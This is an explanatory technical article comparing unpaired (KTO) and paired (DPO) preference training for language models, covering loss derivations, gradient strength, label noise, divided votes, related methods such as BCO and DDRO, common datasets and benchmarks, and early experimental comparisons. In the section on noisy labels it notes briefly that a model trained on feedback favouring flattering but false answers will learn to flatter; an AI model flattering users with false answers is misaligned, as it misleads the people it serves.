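# Unpaired versus paired preference training when feedback is scarce or imbalanced

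## Two kinds of feedback and the training methods that use them

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements of its answers, usually from people but sometimes from another model. A rater can either compare two answers and pick the better one, or mark a single answer good or bad. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in 2023, is the standard method for comparisons. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only the single marks. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), who introduced KTO, reported that it matches or exceeds DPO on models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On one 7-billion-parameter model, it still beat DPO after they had discarded 90% of the good examples. If that holds generally, it matters a good deal in practice, because single marks are much easier to get than comparisons.

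Preference training normally follows two earlier stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but uses a smaller set of instructions with suitable responses, so that the model learns to answer a request rather than just continue it. Before DPO, the third stage was usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collected comparisons, trained a separate reward model to predict them, and used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that one loss function, applied directly to the comparisons, can replace both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course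 on post-training that many groups outside the large companies were then struggling to reproduce RLHF, and that most openly released "aligned" models had only been through SFT.

### Preference pairs and single marks

Suppose someone asks a model how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk. Answer A gives six minutes from the moment the water boils, and adds that a cold water bath will stop the cooking. Answer B is just "six minutes". A rater who sees both picks A. That choice is recorded as a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the two responses, and a label for the one the rater preferred. If two users instead ask the same question and each gets only one of the answers, both will probably click thumbs-up. Each click is an unpaired binary label, which rates a single response, so the two clicks don't show that A is better than B.

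A pair costs more to collect than a single mark because someone has to produce a second response to the same prompt, and a rater has to read both before giving one label. A deployed product normally shows one answer, so users can give a thumbs-up during ordinary use, while a comparison needs its own interface and often paid raters. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) say that money, time and annotators' knowledge limit human preference data, so they used GPT-4 instead of people. Ethayarajh and colleagues developed KTO because single marks cost less to collect than pairs. They expected single marks to be a weaker signal but hoped that a larger volume would make up for it.

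Paired feedback does have advantages. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, studied language models as raters and noted that grading one answer at a time can miss subtle differences between two answers. They also expected absolute scores to shift more than comparisons when the judge changes. Human raters plausibly have the same trouble, since they need a standard to call an answer good but not to say which of two is better.

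### The DPO loss

DPO and KTO both measure the model in training against a frozen copy of its starting point. This copy is the reference model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it is normally the output of SFT. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the implicit reward is

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. Subtracting the logs gives the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. If training has doubled the probability of a response, its implicit reward is log 2, or about 0.69. A response whose probability has not moved has a reward of 0, and one that has become less likely has a negative reward. DPO multiplies this quantity by a constant, β.

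β comes from RLHF, where the aim is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. (The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another.) A large β makes movement expensive and keeps the model near its starting point, while a small one leaves it free to drift. The best possible model under this objective has a simple form: it takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the true reward, and divides by a normalising sum $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

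$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

with $\pi^*$ the best model. The trouble is $Z(x)$, which runs over every possible response and is far too expensive to compute.

Rafailov and colleagues remove it by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons. In that model the probability that response $y_w$ beats response $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the same $\beta \log Z(x)$ sits in both rewards and the subtraction cancels it. What remains is the DPO loss:

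$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta r_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all pairs. The loss falls as the gap between the two implicit rewards widens. The loss depends only on this gap, so, as Lambert points out, the probability of the preferred response can fall during DPO training if the probability of the other response falls faster.

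$Z(x)$ cancels only when a method compares two responses to the same prompt. It remains when the feedback is a thumbs-up on a single response, so an unpaired method needs another source for its baseline.

### The KTO loss

Prospect theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes how people value uncertain outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, with losses weighing more than gains of the same size. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the reference point and a curve that flattens on both sides of it. They replaced the theory's power function with the logistic function because the exponent made training numerically unstable.

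The default KTO loss is

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big],$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.} \end{cases}$$

The average now runs over single responses, which are called "desirable" if marked good and "undesirable" if marked bad. The implicit reward $r_\theta$ is the same log-ratio as before, $z_0$ is the reference point, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens, which in practice limits drift much as it does in DPO. The first term, $\lambda_y$, equals $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ according to the label, and only keeps the loss from going below zero. For example, with β = 0.1, both weights equal to 1, a reference point of 2, and an implicit reward of 5, a desirable response has a loss of 1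 − σ(0.3), or about 0.43. If the same response is undesirable, its loss is about 0.57, and training pushes its probability down. The formula has not changed since 2024. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) gives each term as λ(1 − σ), which is the same expression rearranged.

In the definition, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, which is the average implicit reward of the trained model's own responses. Subtracting it keeps training from improving the objective by raising the likelihood of desirable responses in a blunt way, because the divergence then rises too and $r_\theta - z_0$ stays the same. If $z_0$ were computed exactly for each prompt, the subtraction would also cancel $Z(x)$ for single responses, as pairing does in DPO. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, $r_\theta - z_0$ would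 then equal 1/β times the difference between the response's true reward and the average true reward of the model's responses to that prompt, so a desirable response would be one whose true reward is above that average.

Getting an exact value would mean sampling fresh responses throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate $z_0$ from the responses already in the batch. They shift the responses by one place, so that prompt 1 sits with response 2, prompt 2 with response 3, and so on round to the beginning. They compute the log-ratio for each of these mismatched combinations, take the average, and replace it with zero if it is negative:

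$$\hat z_0 = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\Big)$$

for a batch of $m$ examples. They avoid the matching responses because those are often in the data precisely for being very good or very bad, with implicit rewards too large to be typical. Every example in the batch shares the one number, so the neat cancellation for each prompt no longer holds exactly.

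The estimate is also biased, as its designers acknowledge. Cutting off negative values raises it, and it can fall if the model learns to avoid bad responses whatever the prompt. Training treats the estimate as a constant and sends no gradient through it. When KTO follows SFT on the same good examples, the estimate soon approaches zero, and the designers suggest fixing it at zero to save computation. The shift only works if the batch has at least two examples. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the manual page for KTO in the TRL training library, recommends at least four per step, because a small batch gives a poor estimate even if the developer accumulates many batches before each update.

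The class weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ multiply the training loss on desirable and undesirable examples, respectively. Developers raise the weight on whichever class is rarer. Both weights default to 1, so KTO as most people run it gives losses no more weight than gains, although it is named after Kahneman and Tversky, who found that people weigh losses more heavily.

### How hard each loss pushes

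The gradient of a loss with respect to a response's log-probability shows how strongly one training step acts on that response. For DPO its size is

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta r_\theta(x,y_l) - \beta r_\theta(x,y_w)\big),$$

the same for both members of a pair. It acts upwards on the preferred response and downwards on the other. For KTO, with $z = r_\theta(x,y) - z_0$, the size is

$$\beta\,\lambda_y\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1 - \sigma(\beta z)\big),$$

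upwards for a desirable response and downwards for an undesirable one.

At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward and the estimated reference point are zero, and σ(0) is 1/2. DPO's gradient therefore starts with a coefficient of β/2 on each response, while KTO's starts with β/4 when its weights are set to 1. With β = 0.1, these coefficients are 0.05 and 0.025. This difference is one reason to check a DPO learning rate before using it for KTO.

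The two pushes also change differently during training. DPO's push grows towards β when the model ranks a pair wrongly and fades once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin. KTO's push is largest when a response's reward is at the reference point and fades as the reward moves above or below it. For example, if the model ranks a pair wrongly and the gap between the two rewards is 3 after multiplication by β, DPO's push is 0.95β. A desirable response equally far below KTO's reference point gets about 0.045β, roughly a twentieth as much. The smaller push is a strength if the example is mislabelled, but a weakness if the label is right and the example is hard.

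### Split pairs, unpaired labels and skewed labels

Most public feedback data consists of preference pairs, so researchers who want to run KTO usually have to convert the pairs into single labels. They label the preferred response in each pair desirable and the other undesirable, which turns *n* pairs into 2*n* examples. Hugging Face's trainer does this automatically when given pairs.

Splitting a pair relies on the assumption that the losing answer is bad. In the egg example, it marks "six minutes" as undesirable, though that answer is correct and a user who saw it alone would probably have liked it. The opposite error can occur when a rater picks the less awful of two awful answers and splitting marks it as desirable. When raters have ranked three answers to a prompt, splitting every possible pair marks the middle answer as desirable once and undesirable once. Ethayarajh and colleagues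 call their own assumption naive and expect a more careful conversion to do better.

Split pairs are a fairly easy setting for an unpaired method. Every prompt has one response marked good and one marked bad, so the classes are equal in size and each bad response has a better answer to the same prompt in the data. Comparing KTO and DPO on split pairs is informative about the two loss functions but not very informative about cheap feedback, because someone has already paid for the comparisons.

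Labels that were unpaired from the start come from thumbs-up buttons or from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the KTO loss to code with binary labels of this kind. Each prompt may have only one response, and the good and bad labels can come from different kinds of prompt. For example, if users mostly approve of a model's recipes and disapprove of its tax advice, the data may contain no examples of good tax advice. This is prompt mismatch. Splitting pairs cannot produce it, because each prompt then has one good and one bad label.

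Skew, where one class heavily outnumbers the other, is a separate issue that can arise with either kind of data. A product whose users click only when annoyed will collect mostly bad ratings. A researcher can also create skew by deleting examples from split pairs, which is how the 90% result was produced. Ethayarajh and colleagues began with equal numbers of good and bad examples and discarded nine tenths of the good ones, leaving one for every ten bad. Most of the bad examples then had no partner in the data, but their labels still came from comparisons. In other runs they kept just one response per prompt, which removed the pairing but did not change where the labels came from. These results are evidence that KTO tolerates skew, but they do not yet show that it copes with real thumbs-up data.

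### Datasets and benchmarks that recur

Many comparisons between methods use UltraFeedback as the training set. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Researchers build pairs by matching a higher-scored answer with a lower-scored one. Because the scores are absolute, researchers can tell when the lower-scored answer was still good, as when an answer averaging 4.5 loses to one averaging 4.75.

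The other main sources are human. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic-HH, for which crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. It contains about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. In the harmlessness part, the workers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response, so the "preferred" answer may be only the less harmful of two bad ones. The labels are also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

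More than 13,500 volunteers wrote the prompts and replies in OpenAssistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports 161,443 messages in 35 languages, though English and Spanish dominate and a small number of people contributed a large share. Volunteers also ranked competing replies to the same message and rated individual messages for quality, so the dataset contains both relative and absolute judgements. The first KTO experiments combined OpenAssistant with Anthropic-HH and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), whose preferences are inferred from votes on human-written comments. In SHP, one comment counts as preferred to another only if it received more votes without having been visible for longer (*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2024).

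GSM8K is the simplest of the tests to interpret. It comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) and contains 8,500 human-written grade-school maths problems that take two to eight steps, with about 1,000 set aside for testing. A solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, so scoring doesn't depend on a judge's taste, although faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer also counts as correct.

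The remaining three use a language model as judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answers with baseline answers from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. The raw win rate favors longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's own score was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. Their correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then recomputes the win rate with the length term set to zero. With this correction, the same two prompts gave scores of 41.9% and 51.6%, and the correlation with rankings by human voters rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A length-controlled win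 rate is therefore much better for comparing DPO with KTO, especially if one of them produces longer answers.

MT-Bench is older and smaller, with 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. But when they showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped the order, it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered 200,000 real user queries down to the 500 difficult prompts in Arena-Hard. Its judge compares each answer with a baseline answer from GPT-4, in both orders.

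Li and colleagues also measured how well the three tests separate models, using the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Across 20 leading models from different developers, the share was 87.4% for Arena-Hard, 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 22.6% for MT-Bench. Two copies of one model that differ only in their preference loss will usually score closer together than these models do, so a small MT-Bench gap between DPO and KTO is weak evidence that either method is better.

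## What the mathematics predicts about noisy and contradictory labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO often did better than DPO on split pairs, even though splitting a pair discards the record of which answer beat which. Part of their explanation is that KTO training gives little weight to labels that are wrong or contradictory. They also argue that a model can fit people's preferences very well without giving them what they value most. They support these claims with a proposition and two theorems, whose proofs are short enough to check by hand.

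### Very easy and very hard examples

KTO's push on a response goes to zero as the response's implicit reward goes to plus or minus infinity (Proposition 4.1), because one of the two σ factors in the previous section's gradient formula vanishes at each extreme. The two methods' pushes below are for β = 0.1 and class weights of 1. Distances are in nats, where one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

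| Distance from the reference point (KTO) or between the two rewards (DPO) | KTO push | DPO push |
|---|---|---|
| 40 nats, right side | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| 10 nats, right side | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 10 nats, wrong side | 0.020 | 0.073 |
| 40 nats, wrong side | 0.0018 | 0.098 |

The two methods treat very easy examples alike, but on very hard ones DPO pushes about 55 times as strongly. A drop of forty nats can come from small changes, because the implicit reward adds up over the whole response. In a 200-token answer, it requires an average drop of only 0.2 nats per token, which makes each token about 18% less likely than under the reference model.

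Suppose a user clicks thumbs-up on an abusive answer by mistake, after other examples have already trained the model to avoid abuse. The answer's reward is far below the reference point, so KTO pushes the model towards it with a strength of only 0.0018. DPO, given a pair with the same mistake, pushes towards the abusive answer with nearly its full strength. But KTO's push depends only on the label and the reward, so a correct label on a difficult answer can have just as little effect. For example, a sound proof in a style to which the model assigns very low probability also gets a push of 0.0018. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting, and expect DPO to work better when the preference data has little noise and few contradictions.

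They suggest a lower β and more passes through the data as a remedy. At β = 0.01, an example 40 nats on the wrong side gets 96% of KTO's maximum push, compared with 7% at β = 0.1. But this also restores the push from mislabelled examples. Raising the learning rate doesn't solve the problem either. Ethayarajh and colleagues find that KTO usually needs 2 to 10 times DPO's learning rate, which is well short of 55 times, and a higher rate enlarges every update, not just those from hard examples.

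The proposition also doesn't protect against wrong labels at the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero and a wrong label has exactly as much influence as a right one. Wrong labels lose influence only after the right ones have moved the model away from them, which requires the errors to be scattered and in the minority. If most users approve of flattering but false answers, the model will learn to flatter, and the labels from the few users who objected will lose influence instead.

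A different argument for KTO's tolerance of noise applies from the first step. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, studied losses for which $\ell(u)+\ell(-u)$ is a constant $K$. If a fraction ε of the labels flip at random, the expected loss on an example becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u)+\varepsilon\,\big(K-\ell(u)\big) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(u)+\varepsilon K.$$

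As long as ε is below one half, this is the clean loss scaled down and shifted by a constant, so the model that is best on clean labels is also best on noisy ones. Nishimori and colleagues proved their result for pairs, but KTO's term $1-\sigma(u)$ has the same symmetry, so the same algebra applies to single labels if the class weights are equal and the reference point is fixed. DPO's loss, $-\log\sigma(u)$, is not symmetric. Random flips shrink the margins that minimize it, although a flexible enough model with unlimited data would still rank the answers correctly.

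Errors are often lopsided, for example when an annotator always favours one model's answers. This doesn't affect the argument for pairs, because swapping the order of the two answers also swaps the label and evens out the error rates. Single labels can't be evened out this way because they have no order to swap. If users wrongly mark 30% of good answers as bad but only 5% of bad answers as good, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is 0.4 for good answers and 0.9 for bad ones, so good answers count for less than half as much as bad ones. A developer who knew both rates could correct for this with the class weights, but the rates are rarely known.

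### Two answers and a divided vote

Theorem 4.3 deals with people who disagree. For one prompt, a share $p$ of voters, more than half, prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, and the rest prefer $b$. Write $u$ for β times the difference between the two implicit rewards. The DPO loss for this prompt is

$$-p\log\sigma(u)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-u).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(u)-p$, so the minimum is where $\sigma(u)=p$, or $u=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Writing the rewards out as probabilities gives

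$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}.$$

DPO therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred answer by a number that depends only on the vote and β. With 60% support and β = 0.1, that number is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model is more than 58 times as likely to produce $b$, the answer that most voters rejected, the best DPO model is still more likely to produce $b$. For example, odds of 1,000 to 1 for $b$ shrink to about 17 to 1.

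A preference of 58 to 1 is about 4.05 nats, which is a small gap between two long texts. Over 300 tokens it comes to 0.0135 nats per token, and two wordings of the same advice could easily differ by more. The theorem's situation is therefore not unusual, at least for close votes, but with 90% support the threshold rises to 22 nats.

The DPO result is less clearly a fault. The odds still move 58-fold towards the majority's choice. They stop there because β penalises moving away from the reference model, and a 60–40 vote is weak evidence. A developer who thinks the penalty is too strong can lower β. At β = 0.01, the trained model would still prefer $b$ only if the reference model favoured it by more than $10^{17}$ to 1.

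For KTO, each vote becomes one desirable and one undesirable label. With equal class weights λ, the expected loss simplifies to

$$\lambda\big[1-(2p-1)\big(\sigma(u_a)-\sigma(u_b)\big)\big],$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are β times each answer's distance from the reference point. The loss keeps falling as $u_a$ rises and $u_b$ falls, whatever the size of the majority, so the optimum puts all the probability on $a$. This treats the reference point as fixed, as training does.

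No real training run reaches that optimum. The net push on $a$ starts at 0.005, a fifth of what a unanimous vote would give, and fades as the gap between the answers widens. A model that starts out strongly in favour of $b$ may still favour it when training ends. The theorem establishes the direction in which training pushes the model, and that KTO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, while DPO's reaches its minimum at a finite gap.

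The same property means that KTO would erase the minority's answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that taking the majority's side conflicts with many theories of fairness, such as that of John Rawls, who judged an arrangement by how it treats the worst off. DPO preserves only slightly more of the minority's answer. If the two answers start out equally likely, the 58-fold shift leaves the minority's answer with 1.7% of the probability, although 40% of voters wanted it. Its probability would match its 40% share of the vote only at β = 1, far above the usual setting.

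### Preferences that run in a circle

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe Theorem 4.3 as evidence that KTO handles intransitive feedback better. Preferences are intransitive when they form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The theorem covers only two answers, which are too few to form a cycle, but the three-answer case can be worked out from the losses.

Take one vote for each of those comparisons. After splitting, every answer has one desirable label and one undesirable label. With equal class weights, the KTO loss on each answer is

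$$\lambda\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)+\lambda\,\sigma(u)=\lambda,$$

a constant. The gradient is zero wherever the model stands, so KTO learns nothing from the cycle. DPO doesn't move either. At the start, A gets a push of β/2 upwards for beating B and β/2 downwards for losing to C, and the same goes for the other two. The one difference is that the starting point is a true minimum of the DPO loss. If other examples disturb the balance between the three answers, DPO pulls them back towards it, while KTO leaves them where they are.

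When the votes in a cycle are uneven, KTO and DPO do move the model, and both rank the answers in the same order. Suppose A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 60 to 40. A has 110 votes in total, C has 100 and B has 90. KTO pushes A up and B down and leaves C alone, since C has as many good labels as bad. At β = 0.1, DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of A over C, and of C over B, by about 3.8. Both methods rank A above C, though most voters preferred C to A. KTO has no special advantage with intransitive preferences in this example, and only goes further than DPO in the direction of the vote totals.

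Unequal class weights change the result for KTO. In the evenly balanced cycle, the loss on each answer becomes $\lambda_D+(\lambda_U-\lambda_D)\,\sigma(u)$. If $\lambda_D$ is 4/3 and $\lambda_U$ is 1, every answer in the cycle gets an upward push, which starts at 0.0083 when β is 0.1. If the larger weight is on undesirable examples, all three answers get a downward push. Nothing in the votes justifies either push. The upward push shifts probability to answers in the data from answers outside it, and the downward push does the reverse.

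The weights also matter for ordinary disagreements, because KTO raises an answer's probability when its share of good marks exceeds $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$. This threshold is one half with equal weights, but one third when $\lambda_D$ is twice $\lambda_U$. In the 60–40 vote, KTO would then raise the probability of both answers, and the majority's answer would no longer get all of it. Theorem 4.3 therefore covers the default equal weights, but not the unequal weights developers use when one class is scarce.

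### Preferences and value

Theorem 4.2 supports the claim that fitting preferences is not the same as maximising value. Adding a term $h(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, to every reward leaves the Bradley-Terry preferences and the optimal model unchanged, but it changes the values that KTO's logistic curve assigns. For instance, a method that learns only from preferences cannot distinguish rewards of 1 and 0 from rewards of 5 and 4, because both pairs imply that 73% of people prefer the better answer. With the reference point at zero and β at 1, however, the first pair has values of 0.73 and 0.50, while both values in the second pair are above 0.98.

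But the proof holds the reference point fixed while the rewards shift. If the reference point is the average reward for the same prompt, as in KTO's definition, then $h(x)$ shifts it by the same amount and the values do not change. The theorem holds only if the reference point doesn't adjust to the prompt. KTO's batch estimate meets this condition, but its designers chose it for speed, not because it describes human value better. Theorem 4.2 is therefore weak support for preferring KTO.

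### Single labels as a bound on the DPO loss

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, justified single labels without any theory of human value. Their method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), treats the implicit reward times β as the score of a classifier that predicts whether an answer is good or bad. The training loss is binary cross-entropy, which is minus the log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. For a good answer with score $a$ and a bad answer to the same prompt with score $b$, the two losses add up to

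$$\log(1+e^{-a})+\log(1+e^{b})=\log\big(1+e^{-(a-b)}+e^{-a}+e^{b}\big).$$

The DPO loss on the same pair is $\log(1+e^{-(a-b)})$. The classifier's loss has two extra positive terms inside the logarithm, so it is always larger. (The printed proof puts these terms outside the logarithm, a slip that does not affect the result.) Training that brings the classifier's loss down to some level therefore also brings the DPO loss below that level, without comparing two answers.

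The bound can be loose. If the good answer scores 5 and the bad one scores 3, the DPO loss is 0.13 but the classifier's loss is 3.06, almost all of it because the bad answer's score is positive. Jung and colleagues therefore subtract a shift δ from both scores. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so it doesn't change and the bound still holds. The gap between the two losses is smallest when δ is halfway between the scores. Here that is 4, which reduces the classifier's loss to 0.63. Without pairs there is no halfway point for each prompt, so BCO uses the midpoint between the average score of all good answers and the average score of all bad ones. In tests on split pairs, the classifier did worse than DPO without the shift and improved greatly with it.

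This gives a second reason for having a reference point, since δ is the reference point in BCO, as $z_0$ is in KTO. The two can differ a good deal in practice. KTO's estimate of $z_0$ cannot go below zero, while δ can, which matters if training lowers the probability of both good and bad answers.

The theorem does not cover KTO. KTO's loss on an example can never exceed its class weight, while the DPO loss grows without limit as the model ranks a pair more wrongly, so no fixed multiple of the KTO loss can be an upper bound on the DPO loss. The two unpaired methods also behave differently when labels conflict. If 60% of an answer's labels are "good", its best score under cross-entropy is $\log 1.5$. This is finite, so the answer the minority prefers keeps some probability. KTO's winner-takes-all behaviour therefore comes from the shape of its loss, not from the use of single labels.

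Jung and colleagues also point out that the sum of the two losses bounds the DPO loss only if the good and bad answers come from the same distribution of prompts. Split pairs satisfy this condition automatically. When the prompts differ, as with the well-liked recipes and the unpopular tax advice, training can reduce the classifier's loss by making the recorded recipes more likely and the recorded tax answers less likely. The lower loss is then not evidence that the model prefers good tax advice to bad, and the probability taken from the recorded tax answers may go to worse ones. BCO corrects for the mismatch by reweighting the bad examples according to their prompts, but KTO does not correct for it.

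### Consistency and the amount of data

A bound on the loss does not show whether more data brings the model closer to what people want. Statisticians call a method consistent if its estimate converges to the truth as the data grows. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, argue that DPO is consistent only if the Bradley-Terry model describes people correctly, and KTO only if prospect theory does. They prove that some preferences, with cycles as the standard example, do not fit any Bradley-Terry model.

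DDRO, like KTO, uses labels on single answers. It treats the reference model's answers as a mixture of answers that people would approve and answers that they would reject, and estimates the ratio between the two distributions. It then trains the model to reproduce the approved distribution, in which an answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times its chance of approval. Suppose that 60% of people approve of $a$ and 40% of $b$, and that the reference model favours $b$ by 30 to 1. DDRO's target still favours $b$ by 20 to 1. If the same shares were votes between the two answers, DPO at β = 0.1 would favour $a$ by about 2 to 1, and KTO would move towards producing only $a$. DDRO can therefore be the least responsive of the three to what most people want, even though it is consistent.

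Higuchi and Suzuki also bound DDRO's error. If the model class contains the target, the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\min(n^+,n^-)}$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of good and bad examples, so it depends on the rarer class. Starting from 10,000 of each, discarding nine tenths of the good examples makes the bound about 3.2 times as large, and adding more bad examples would not reduce it. This is at odds with the idea that plentiful thumbs-down data can replace scarce thumbs-up data, but it is only an upper bound on the error, and for a different method from KTO. The bound is also far too large to predict actual errors, because it contains one over the square of the smallest probability of any approved answer, and whole texts have tiny probabilities.

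Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, point out that DDRO's guarantee fails in practice because its designers had to alter the loss to stop the gradients from exploding. Their variant, RDRO, compares the approved answers with the mixture of approved and rejected answers, instead of with the rejected answers alone. This ratio cannot grow without limit, so the loss needs no alteration, and the bound no longer depends on the minute probability. Both proofs assume that good and bad labels share one prompt distribution and that the approval rate is the same for every prompt. A model that is better at recipes than at tax advice violates the second assumption, and Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that their own datasets may violate it too.

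Takahashi and colleagues tested the methods on data with only one answer per prompt. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters reached a length-controlled win rate of 17.3% with RDRO and 9.3% with KTO. On split pairs, the two methods were close for the three smaller models, but RDRO led by about three points on the 8-billion-parameter model. The KTO figures may be too low, since they trained every method at a tenth of the learning rate that KTO's designers recommend for the same optimiser.

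*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a lower bound on how often a reward model trained on pairs will rank new pairs correctly. The bound improves with margin (how far apart the true rewards of the compared answers are) and connectivity (how well the comparisons link the answers). If no chain of comparisons links two groups of answers, we cannot tell from the votes which group is better. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses the same two quantities for pairs that contain the best of several sampled answers. Single labels don't require such a chain, but raters must apply the same standard throughout.

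In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing the two kinds of feedback directly. They start with numerical scores and ask whether a reward model should learn the scores themselves or the differences between scores for the same prompt. In their setting, a score is the answer's quality plus an offset shared by all answers to the prompt. For example, answers to an easy prompt might score 9 and 7, and answers to a hard one 4 and 2. Taking differences removes the offset, much as pairing removes $Z(x)$ in DPO. If the reward model cannot represent the offset, the error bound for learning from the scores includes a term that more data does not reduce and that is absent from the bound for differences.

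However, learning from differences loses information when the answers to a prompt rarely differ in the way that matters, because few pairs are informative and subtraction removes information contained in the absolute scores. In a simulation with no offset, learning from scores did better than learning from differences in every run where the answers varied at all in the feature that mattered. As the offset grew, learning from differences overtook learning from scores.

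Lee and colleagues then trained simple reward models on language-model answers to 800 prompts, scored by three existing reward models. Training on differences was clearly better for all three only with at least 64 scored answers per prompt, and with 512 it cut the shortfall from the best available answer by 10% to 24%. Preference datasets typically have two to four answers per prompt. Lee and colleagues used squared error on numerical scores in these experiments, and they leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the logistic losses used with preference data.

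## The original experiments comparing KTO with DPO

The mathematics doesn't settle whether KTO or DPO should do better on ordinary preference data, because KTO makes only weak updates on hard examples, which can help or hurt. When Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the two methods after SFT, KTO roughly tied with DPO on human preferences and won by its largest margins on UltraFeedback, where the ratings come from GPT-4.

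### Seven models trained on human preferences

The main comparison used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and first-generation Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. After SFT, each model was trained on a mixture of preference data from Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP. DPO used the data as pairs, while KTO used the pairs split into individual responses. Both methods used the same batch size, optimiser and other shared settings.

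GPT-4 then compared each trained model's response with the SFT target, the response in the dataset that SFT would teach the model to imitate, on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. Outside Anthropic-HH, the target wasn't always the response that raters had preferred, so a model could win more than half its comparisons without matching the best answers in the data. Ethayarajh, in Contextual AI's announcement, *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, describes the baseline as the human-preferred response, which would be a harder test. The baseline affects how impressive a given win rate is, but not the comparison between KTO and DPO, since both were compared with the same targets.

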